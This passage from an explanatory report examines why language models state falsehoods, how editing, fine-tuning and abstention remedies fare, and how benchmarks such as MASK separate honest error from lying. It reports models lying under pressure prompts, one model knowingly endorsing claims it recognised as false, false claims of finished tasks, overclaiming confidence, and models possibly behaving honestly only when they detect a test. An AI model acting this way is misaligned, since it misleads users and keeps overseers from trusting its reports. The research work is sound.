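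### Correcting or filtering the training text

Experiments with planted medical falsehoods show that removing false text from training data can work on inherited errors, since models trained without the false articles produced less harmful content. In ordinary training text, it is hard to find and remove false passages without losing true ones. *SynthSentry* (2026) tested a filter for synthetic text on a very small scale. It mixed eight facts about fictional entities with synthetic text, divided the result into 37 portions, and removed the portions that the filter scored highest. Removing the synthetic text brought no benefit, because the model had learned the facts even with that text present. When the filter removed three quarters of the portions, it also deleted documents that stated the facts, and recall fell to 75% in one version of the experiment and 62.5% in the other. Excessive filtering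 can thus replace inherited errors with gaps in knowledge, which lead to fabrication.

*PretrainRL* (2026) argues that factual errors come mainly from the uneven distribution of facts in pretraining text, not from noise or pollution. If so, even a perfect filter would leave most errors in place. This fits the attempt to trace wrong answers with TrackStar, which found few influential passages that stated those answers.

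*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the team behind the medical experiments checked the models' outputs against a database of established biomedical relationships, rather than relying on cleaning the training text. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. It does not depend on how a claim arose, so it could catch a fabricated drug interaction as readily as an inherited one.

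### Editing stored facts

*Knowledge editing* changes a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact with another. ROME, a widely used method, adjusts a single layer so that the model's internal representation of a subject leads to the new answer. Knowledge editing should work well for stale knowledge and inherited errors, where the weights link a subject to a specific wrong answer.

Tests of knowledge editing often used facts that the model already had right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama2-7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three standard sets before any editing. They built a new test from about 2,000 verified errors for each of three models. One such error was the outdated answer that Ilya Sutskever is OpenAI's chief scientist. A fine-tuning method that had scored nearly 100% on the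 older sets corrected only about 60% of the real errors in two of the models.

The two most effective methods left the original weights unchanged. One puts the new fact in the prompt. The other, GRACE, stores corrections separately and applies them when a matching question arrives, but it made answers to differently worded questions worse than before. Most methods also failed when a question required a further step, such as where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. Huang and colleagues did not sort the errors by origin, but before editing, the models answered some alternative versions of the same questions correctly, so some of the errors were probably recall failures that did not need a new fact.

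Repeated edits cause more damage. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that change a model's weights with SCR, which keeps new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, edited with the weight-changing method ROME, produced the new fact in 36% of cases after a single edit and 1% after a long sequence of edits. With AlphaEdit, the most stable of the weight-changing methods, the figures were 43% and 46%. With SCR, they were 85% and 90%. On questions that required applying the new fact, the model scored 45% with SCR and 8% with AlphaEdit after the long sequence.

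Ren and colleagues explain the damage geometrically. Activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Let c be the change that an edit causes along one direction, and s the typical size of the activations in that direction before the edit. The relative change is then

R = |c|/s

If an edit shifts activations by 0.1 along two directions with typical sizes of 10 and 0.01, the relative change R is 0.01 for the first and 10 for the second, so the shift is negligible in the first direction but much larger than the original signal in the second. Further edits can add to it. For ROME, larger relative changes were associated with worse performance on every measure, but AlphaEdit showed no significant relationship, so relative change is at best part of the explanation.

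Thinking can also undo an edit. Ren and colleagues observed reasoning models that had learned to begin with the new answer but then recalled the outdated fact while thinking. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, report better results in ordinary chat. They edited false facts into models and asked questions that combined the new fact with another one. After an edit with ROME, Qwen3.5-9B's score for consistency with the new fact rose from 6.4 to 65.8 out of 100. In most of the correct answers, the model wrote out the edited fact and then applied the other one. Older tests had the model complete a sentence immediately, so it could not write out the edited fact first.

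Even so, the edits also affected questions they should not have. When Ye and colleagues asked about a different property of the same subject, Qwen preferred the newly inserted answer to the correct one in 67% of cases with ROME and 75% with MEMIT, a related method. For example, after an edit placing the Hestvik Line's head office in Ålesund, a model might give Ålesund as the name of the company's founder.

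Editing can also weaken other remedies. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, measured whether models chose correctly between a supplied passage and their own conflicting answer about an unedited fact. After a sequence of edits, the error rate among the most confident quarter of these decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. A developer who edits many stale facts may therefore make the model worse at using documents about the facts left unedited.

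### Fine-tuning on new facts

Fine-tuning a model to fill gaps in its knowledge can cause errors about facts it already had. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this in Google's PaLM 2-S. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave it in 170 attempts across ten sets of example questions. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

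The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, accuracy on the test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of all training examples. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned them all. In the most extreme case, where the model trained for a long time on only unknown facts, its accuracy was 56% on facts it had previously answered correctly every time. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

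*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found a related effect in long answers, where fine-tuning on text that a model had written and judged to be true reduced false statements more than fine-tuning on verified facts did.

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer without any basis, which would make the new errors fabrications. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that similarity between names matters most. Teaching a small Qwen model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece contributed to errors about real cities such as Milan. When random identifiers replaced the invented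 names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting.

Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 percentage points. With *self-distillation*, the loss was about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. This method uses a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning as a reference, and further training penalises departures from the copy's probabilities as well as errors on the new facts. Updating only the attention layers also preserved most known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones, so this approach suits fine-tuning meant only to teach a style of answering. The 2024 result therefore describes ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't show that every way of adding facts to the weights must cause errors.

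### Training or forcing a model to abstain

Abstention should help most with fabrications, because the model has no true answer to give. Refusal experiments on LLaMA-3-8B support this, since training the model to refuse worked far better on errors that hardly depended on the subject than on errors that did. Changing the scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would also encourage abstention, but it can only help when the model has low confidence in its wrong answers.

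Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with an external gate that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three answers, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased, and C is the share of its main words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55. The test used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models.

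GPT-4o should have abstained when two supplied sources contradicted each other, but it usually chose one and repeated that source's claim consistently. The gate let through 70% of such answers. With A = 1, P = 0.7 and C = 0.4, for example, S is only 0.3 and the answer passes. The instruction stopped all of them, but it also made GPT-4o refuse one of ten questions that it could have answered from the text. A memorised misconception or an old office-holder's name would probably also pass the gate, because the model would repeat it consistently.

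Hintsanen also asked the models 100 TruthfulQA questions without giving them any documents, and counted every answer as a hallucination, true or not. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers, but a system that refused every question would have scored 100%, so these results do not show that the gate can separate false answers from true ones.

### Checking and repairing steps

If a model reasons badly from true premises, checking each inference should reveal the error. But if this remedy works, that doesn't prove the error came from bad reasoning, because writing out the steps can also help the model recall facts.

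*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested repair in the middle of an answer by replacing an early false statement with the correct fact and letting three models continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the statement with a different false one worked about as well, so the drop is not strong evidence that the first falsehood caused the later errors. After the different false statement, 60.8% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, and the difference was not significant. Removing the original statement may have helped more than adding the truth, or the models may have written less afterwards.

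This control matters whenever investigators use a remedy as evidence of an error's origin. If adding the correct fact improves an answer, but adding another false statement improves it just as much, the improvement doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. Tests of documents, edits and rewordings could include a comparable dummy treatment, such as an irrelevant document of the same length.

### Supplying a correct document

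Giving the model a document that states the answer should correct most errors, whatever their origin. If the Hestvik Line's own page gives Ålesund, it can correct a guess, an old address or a mistake copied from a travel guide. Putting the new fact in the prompt was among the most effective methods in Huang and colleagues' test, and SCR outperformed every weight-changing method that Ren and colleagues tested. Neither method required knowing why the model had been wrong. The drawbacks are longer prompts and slower answers, and Huang and colleagues found that a model corrected this way gave up the right answer relatively easily when a user objected.

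Diagnosing an error's origin can still save work. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15% concluded that errors required external knowledge, and most of those had not checked whether rewording the question was enough. But trying ten rewordings may take more work than a single search, and the system can't identify which rewording worked without the right answer.

Misreasoning is the main exception, because a model can have every premise it needs from a document and still draw the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.5's causal errors in HalluWorld's grid game were of this kind, and another document with the same observations would probably not have helped.

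Inherited errors are a less obvious exception. A search engine may return the same websites that supplied the falsehood in training, which would then seem to confirm it. Someone who knows that forty pages copied a company's address from one travel guide can exclude all forty and look for the company's own page or its entry in a public register.

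## What the origin of a falsehood says about honesty

A model can give a false answer without being dishonest, though people sometimes call false answers lies. *Truthfulness* means saying what is true, and *honesty* means saying what one believes. Suppose the Hestvik Line's head office is in Ålesund. A model's answer about its location can be true or false, and the model may or may not believe it, so there are four possibilities.

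| What the model believes | It answers "Ålesund" | It answers "Bergen" |
|---|---|---|
| Ålesund | True and honest | False and dishonest |
| Bergen | True but dishonest | False but honest |

Anyone who can look up the address can tell the columns apart, but they need evidence about the model to tell the rows apart. Much of that evidence also helps identify an error's origin.

### Belief in operational terms

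*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard philosophical definition of a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Philosophers and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so the paper defines belief by behaviour. A model believes whatever it answers when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should give directions to Paris when asked the way to the French capital.

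This makes belief testable, with some odd results. A model that gives a different birthday each time has no belief about the birthday, so it can't lie about it. A model that always guesses "Bergen" does have a belief, even if no training text gives the location. If post-training taught a model to give everyone the same false answer, the model would also give that answer to neutral questions, and an investigator would record it as the model's belief. The definition therefore only exposes falsehoods that a model tells in some situations but not others.

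### The four origins and the knowing falsehood

An inherited error is normally honest. If a model learned from forty web pages that the Hestvik Line's office is in Bergen and answers "Bergen", it is saying what it believes. An answer based on stale knowledge is normally honest too, although a model that knows its cutoff and today's date could add that the office may have moved.

Misreasoning is honest if the model states the conclusion it actually reached. A borderline case is *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches conclusions that suit its task and that change when the task changes. Anthropic tests for this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Each conclusion may be sincere, but a pattern of errors that favors the task is not an innocent mistake like a slip in subtraction.

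Fabrication is harder to classify, because a model that makes up an answer may have no belief to report or contradict.

A model can also state something it believes is false. Suppose a booking site instructs its assistant to tell customers that the Hestvik Line is in Bergen, so that complaints go to an empty office. The assistant answers "Ålesund" in any neutral conversation but tells customers "Bergen". This *knowing falsehood* belongs to none of the four origins, even though its content may be copied from old web pages or made up. The model already knows the correct answer and would give it if the instruction were removed, whereas correcting the training text would have prevented an inherited error.

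### MASK

Ren and colleagues built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure knowing falsehoods. It has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The test works as follows:

1. The model responds to a *pressure prompt*, which gives it a reason to misstate the fact.
2. It answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions.
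3. A second language model extracts the answer from each response and marks evasive ones.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers. If they differ, the example counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has no belief and the example does not count as a lie.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts push the model to misreport well-known facts or facts given privately in its instructions. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

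Across 27 models, accuracy was a poor guide to honesty. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 with honesty). Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

Ren and colleagues wrote MASK's situations so that a false response could plausibly mislead someone, but the benchmark does not separately check whether a model intends to deceive. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but a model rereading its response without the pressure may recognise a falsehood it missed while writing.

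The headline score is the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers raise it. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 100 examples, is honest in 30, evades in 40 and has no consistent belief in 10. It scores 80%, although it lied in 20 of the 50 cases where it had a belief and gave a definite answer. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, criticises the score for this reason. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators answered a similar objection by saying that a model that always evades never lies, at least in the sense of asserting falsehoods.

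### Factual error and dishonesty in system cards

Some *system cards*, the reports developers publish on the testing of new models, report factual error and dishonesty separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections for factual hallucinations, questions with false premises, MASK, and hallucinations about the model's input. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model correctly answered 70.2% of questions in a version of SimpleQA, compared with about 46% for the best earlier Claude model. Its honesty score on MASK was 95.4%, the same as the previous best. Factual accuracy improved greatly without a gain in measured honesty, though a MASK score that high leaves little room for improvement.

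The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 separates the two in the same way. To measure factual error, Anthropic used AA-Omniscience, in which models answer questions on 41 topics without searching. Mythos 5.1's net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The net score doesn't reflect this trade-off, since a model with 75% correct and 18% incorrect answers gets the same 0.57 as one with 57% correct and none incorrect. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on this benchmark for factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models decline instead of answering wrongly.

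On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When the instructions steered it that way, it was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its thinking, it recognised that such claims were false but went along with them, partly because it judged them "low-harm". This is unusually direct evidence of knowing falsehood, because the recognition came before the answer. The claims surely came from training text, where a search would find them, but it would be wrong to classify them as inherited error, because the model had recognised that they were false.

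In a separate audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. For example, it was less likely to claim it had finished a task when it had not. The two results are compatible because a model can mislead users less on its own initiative and still follow more instructions to state falsehoods.

Even separate measures can mix errors with lies. The audit's definition of input hallucination includes both hallucinating and "materially misrepresenting" the contents of files, so a model that misread a file would get the same mark as one that knowingly misreported it. Other developers give less detail. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card for GPT-6 Astra omits even the number of items in its hallucination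 test.

High scores on MASK may also overstate how honest models are in ordinary use. *Smarter Models Lie Less* warns that capable models may recognise that the test scenarios are fictional and behave honestly only in them.

### Scoring answers by what was available

MASK is of little use for assessing a model that makes up an answer because it has no belief. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) measures this behaviour directly. It defines *epistemic honesty* as matching the strength of one's claims to one's justification for them. By this definition, a model that states a guess as fact is dishonest even if the guess is right.

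They wrote 3,000 questions, 750 of each type, whose answers the model should not have.

| Type of question | Why the model should lack the answer | Correct answers given without qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entity | The person, place or work does not exist. | None possible |
| Post-cutoff event | It happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. | 4.8% |
| Obscure fact | The fact is true but rarely mentioned. | 23.6% |
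| Withheld detail | The question comes with a document from which the answer has been removed. | None possible |

The figure for obscure facts suggests that models did know some of these answers, so an attempt to answer was not always unjustified.

The researchers switched off search and excluded responses that used thinking. A program sorted each answer as an abstention, a qualified answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified false one. In a separate turn, the model stated its confidence. The overall score is

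0.30R + 0.45(1 − F) + 0.25C

where R is the share of abstentions and qualified answers, F is the share of unqualified false answers, and C measures calibration on unqualified answers. To calculate C, they sorted these answers into ten bands by stated confidence, averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy with larger bands counting for more, and subtracted the result from 1. If a model is 90% confident in ten answers and gets three right, the gap is 0.6 and C is 0.4.

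These are the results for six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Abstained or qualified (R) | Unqualified false answers (F) | Calibration (C) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 16.0% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 32.3% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 49.7% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 63.1% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
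| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 65.3% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The exact levels are unreliable. People who classified a sample of 560 responses found abstention or qualification about 14 percentage points more often than the program had. The program's bias was smaller for the Claude models, so the program probably exaggerated their lead, but the Claude models also held the top four places under the human labels.

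Models that declined to invent one kind of thing did not always decline to invent another. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on fabricated entities and first on withheld details. Developers therefore need different tests for whether a model makes up citations and whether it fills gaps in a contract.

### Fabrication as bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that ChatGPT's false output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than hallucination or lying. Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters, who are indifferent to the truth, from liars, who care about it enough to hide it. The three argue that language models produce plausible text without regard to whether it is true. They call this *soft* bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. *Hard* bullshit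 does require that intention, so whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether it has intentions at all.

Şenol and colleagues cite a related idea from DeVilling, who argues that training on human feedback produces a "polite liar" by rewarding answers that seem sincere over answers backed by good evidence.

Şenol and colleagues came close to testing whether models are wholly indifferent to truth by restoring the missing details in 259 of their documents. Across all the models, 96.6% of responses held back when the detail was missing, and 99.2% were correct when it was present. Complete indifference doesn't easily explain this difference, since an indifferent model would use evidence only to make its answers sound plausible. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 restored questions correctly but gave unqualified false answers to most of the 3,000 main questions, so a model's care in answering from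 a document need not extend to answering from its own knowledge.

A defender of the bullshit account could reply that training has merely made "the document does not say" the most plausible response. But if sensitivity to evidence never counts as concern for truth, no behavioural test could count against the account. The account also applies equally to true and false answers, since the same process produces both. It is therefore a criticism of language models in general and cannot help decide whether a particular "Bergen" was invented, copied or out of date.

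### Fabrication as confabulation

In medicine, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive anyone, as some patients with memory damage do. Applied to models, the term implies that a fabrication is sincere: the model fills a gap and has no sign that anything is wrong. (Kim and colleagues' label of the same name implies nothing about sincerity.)

Errors about familiar subjects fit this description best, because Cheang and colleagues' probes could barely distinguish them from correct recall. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may have no internal signal it could use to detect the error.

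The term "confabulation" fits guesses about unfamiliar subjects less well. A patient who confabulates usually believes the story, but a model that gives five different birthdays for the same person in five attempts shows no stable belief in any of them. Networks also often detect that a name is unfamiliar. Hicks and colleagues further object that "confabulation" makes false answers sound like a breakdown, although the model produces true answers in the same way.

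### Fabrication as overclaiming

A harsher view is that the model has an internal sign that it doesn't know the answer, and answers anyway. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, looked for such a sign in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They labelled a question "known" if all five of a model's answers appeared correct and "unknown" if all five appeared wrong. A probe that read the model's activations before it answered usually predicted the label with over 85% accuracy. That figure excludes questions with mixed results, which would have been harder to predict. The Commit-Abstain Circuit is further evidence that models can represent a question as unanswerable and still favour answering it.

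However, researchers may be able to decode a signal that the model cannot use. A blood test can reveal a vitamin deficiency the patient doesn't know about, and nobody would accuse the patient of hiding it. Similarly, a probe that researchers train on labelled examples can detect a pattern that the model itself does not use. Liang and colleagues suggest that models never learned to use this signal when answering, because fine-tuning often requires a reasonable-looking answer to every question. They trained models to prefer a correct answer to an admission of uncertainty, and an admission of uncertainty to a false answer, and report that this improved honesty. If the signal affected answers properly only after this training, the original model may not have been withholding anything.

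Changing the signal and checking whether the model's behavior changes gives better evidence that the model can use it. Ferrando and colleagues' unfamiliarity feature affects the model's behavior when they strengthen it artificially, but its normal strength may be too low to prevent a guess.

A model's stated confidence is evidence that can be gathered without examining the network's internals. GPT-5.4-mini answered 72% of the 3,000 questions without qualification, and about 12% of those answers were correct. Its calibration score of 0.63 means that its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 37 percentage points, so its average stated confidence in those answers was at most about 49%. When asked, it expressed substantial doubt that its answers had not mentioned. Omitting this doubt comes closer to overclaiming than omitting doubt that only a probe detects, because the model could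 express it. However, the sorting program may have missed qualifications in some answers, and the question about confidence may itself have prompted the doubt.

### Evidence for a charge of dishonesty

Before accusing a model of lying, an investigator should try to rule out that it lacked the correct information or failed to recall it. The investigator doesn't need to know which page the false claim came from. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a customer that the Hestvik Line is in Bergen. The following findings are ordered roughly from weaker to stronger evidence that the assistant knew the claim was false.

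| Finding | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|
| The training text states that the office is in Ålesund. | Training may never have stored the fact in the weights. |
| The model completes the original passage with "Ålesund". | The fact may be out of reach without the passage. |
| The model answers "Ålesund" to neutral questions. | Something in the customer's conversation may have disrupted recall. |
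| The model's thinking gives Ålesund just before it answers "Bergen". | The written thinking may not have determined the answer, or the answer may belong to an agreed fiction. |

The third explanation is a problem for MASK too. The HK+ errors in Simhi and colleagues' experiments also contradicted answers a model had given reliably, and some of the prompts that caused them gave the model no reason to deceive. A fairer test would pair each pressure prompt with one of similar length and style that gives no motive for lying. If a model contradicted its belief in 30 of 100 cases with the motive and 12 of 100 without it, the motive would account for about 18 of the 30 contradictions.

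Whether a falsehood deceives also depends on its audience. A conspiracy theory written at a novelist's request deceives nobody, but the same text could deceive the public if it were sent out as news. If the assistant said "Bergen" because the booking site had instructed it to, the site's owner shares the blame and may deserve most of it.

To support a charge of overclaiming, an investigator has to show that the model could have reported its doubt but didn't. The investigator could ask for a confidence estimate before the answer, then repeat the test without that request to see whether it changes what the model writes. If the model puts its confidence at 45% and then states without qualification that the office is in Bergen, it has overstated what it knows, whether it got "Bergen" from an old directory or made it up.
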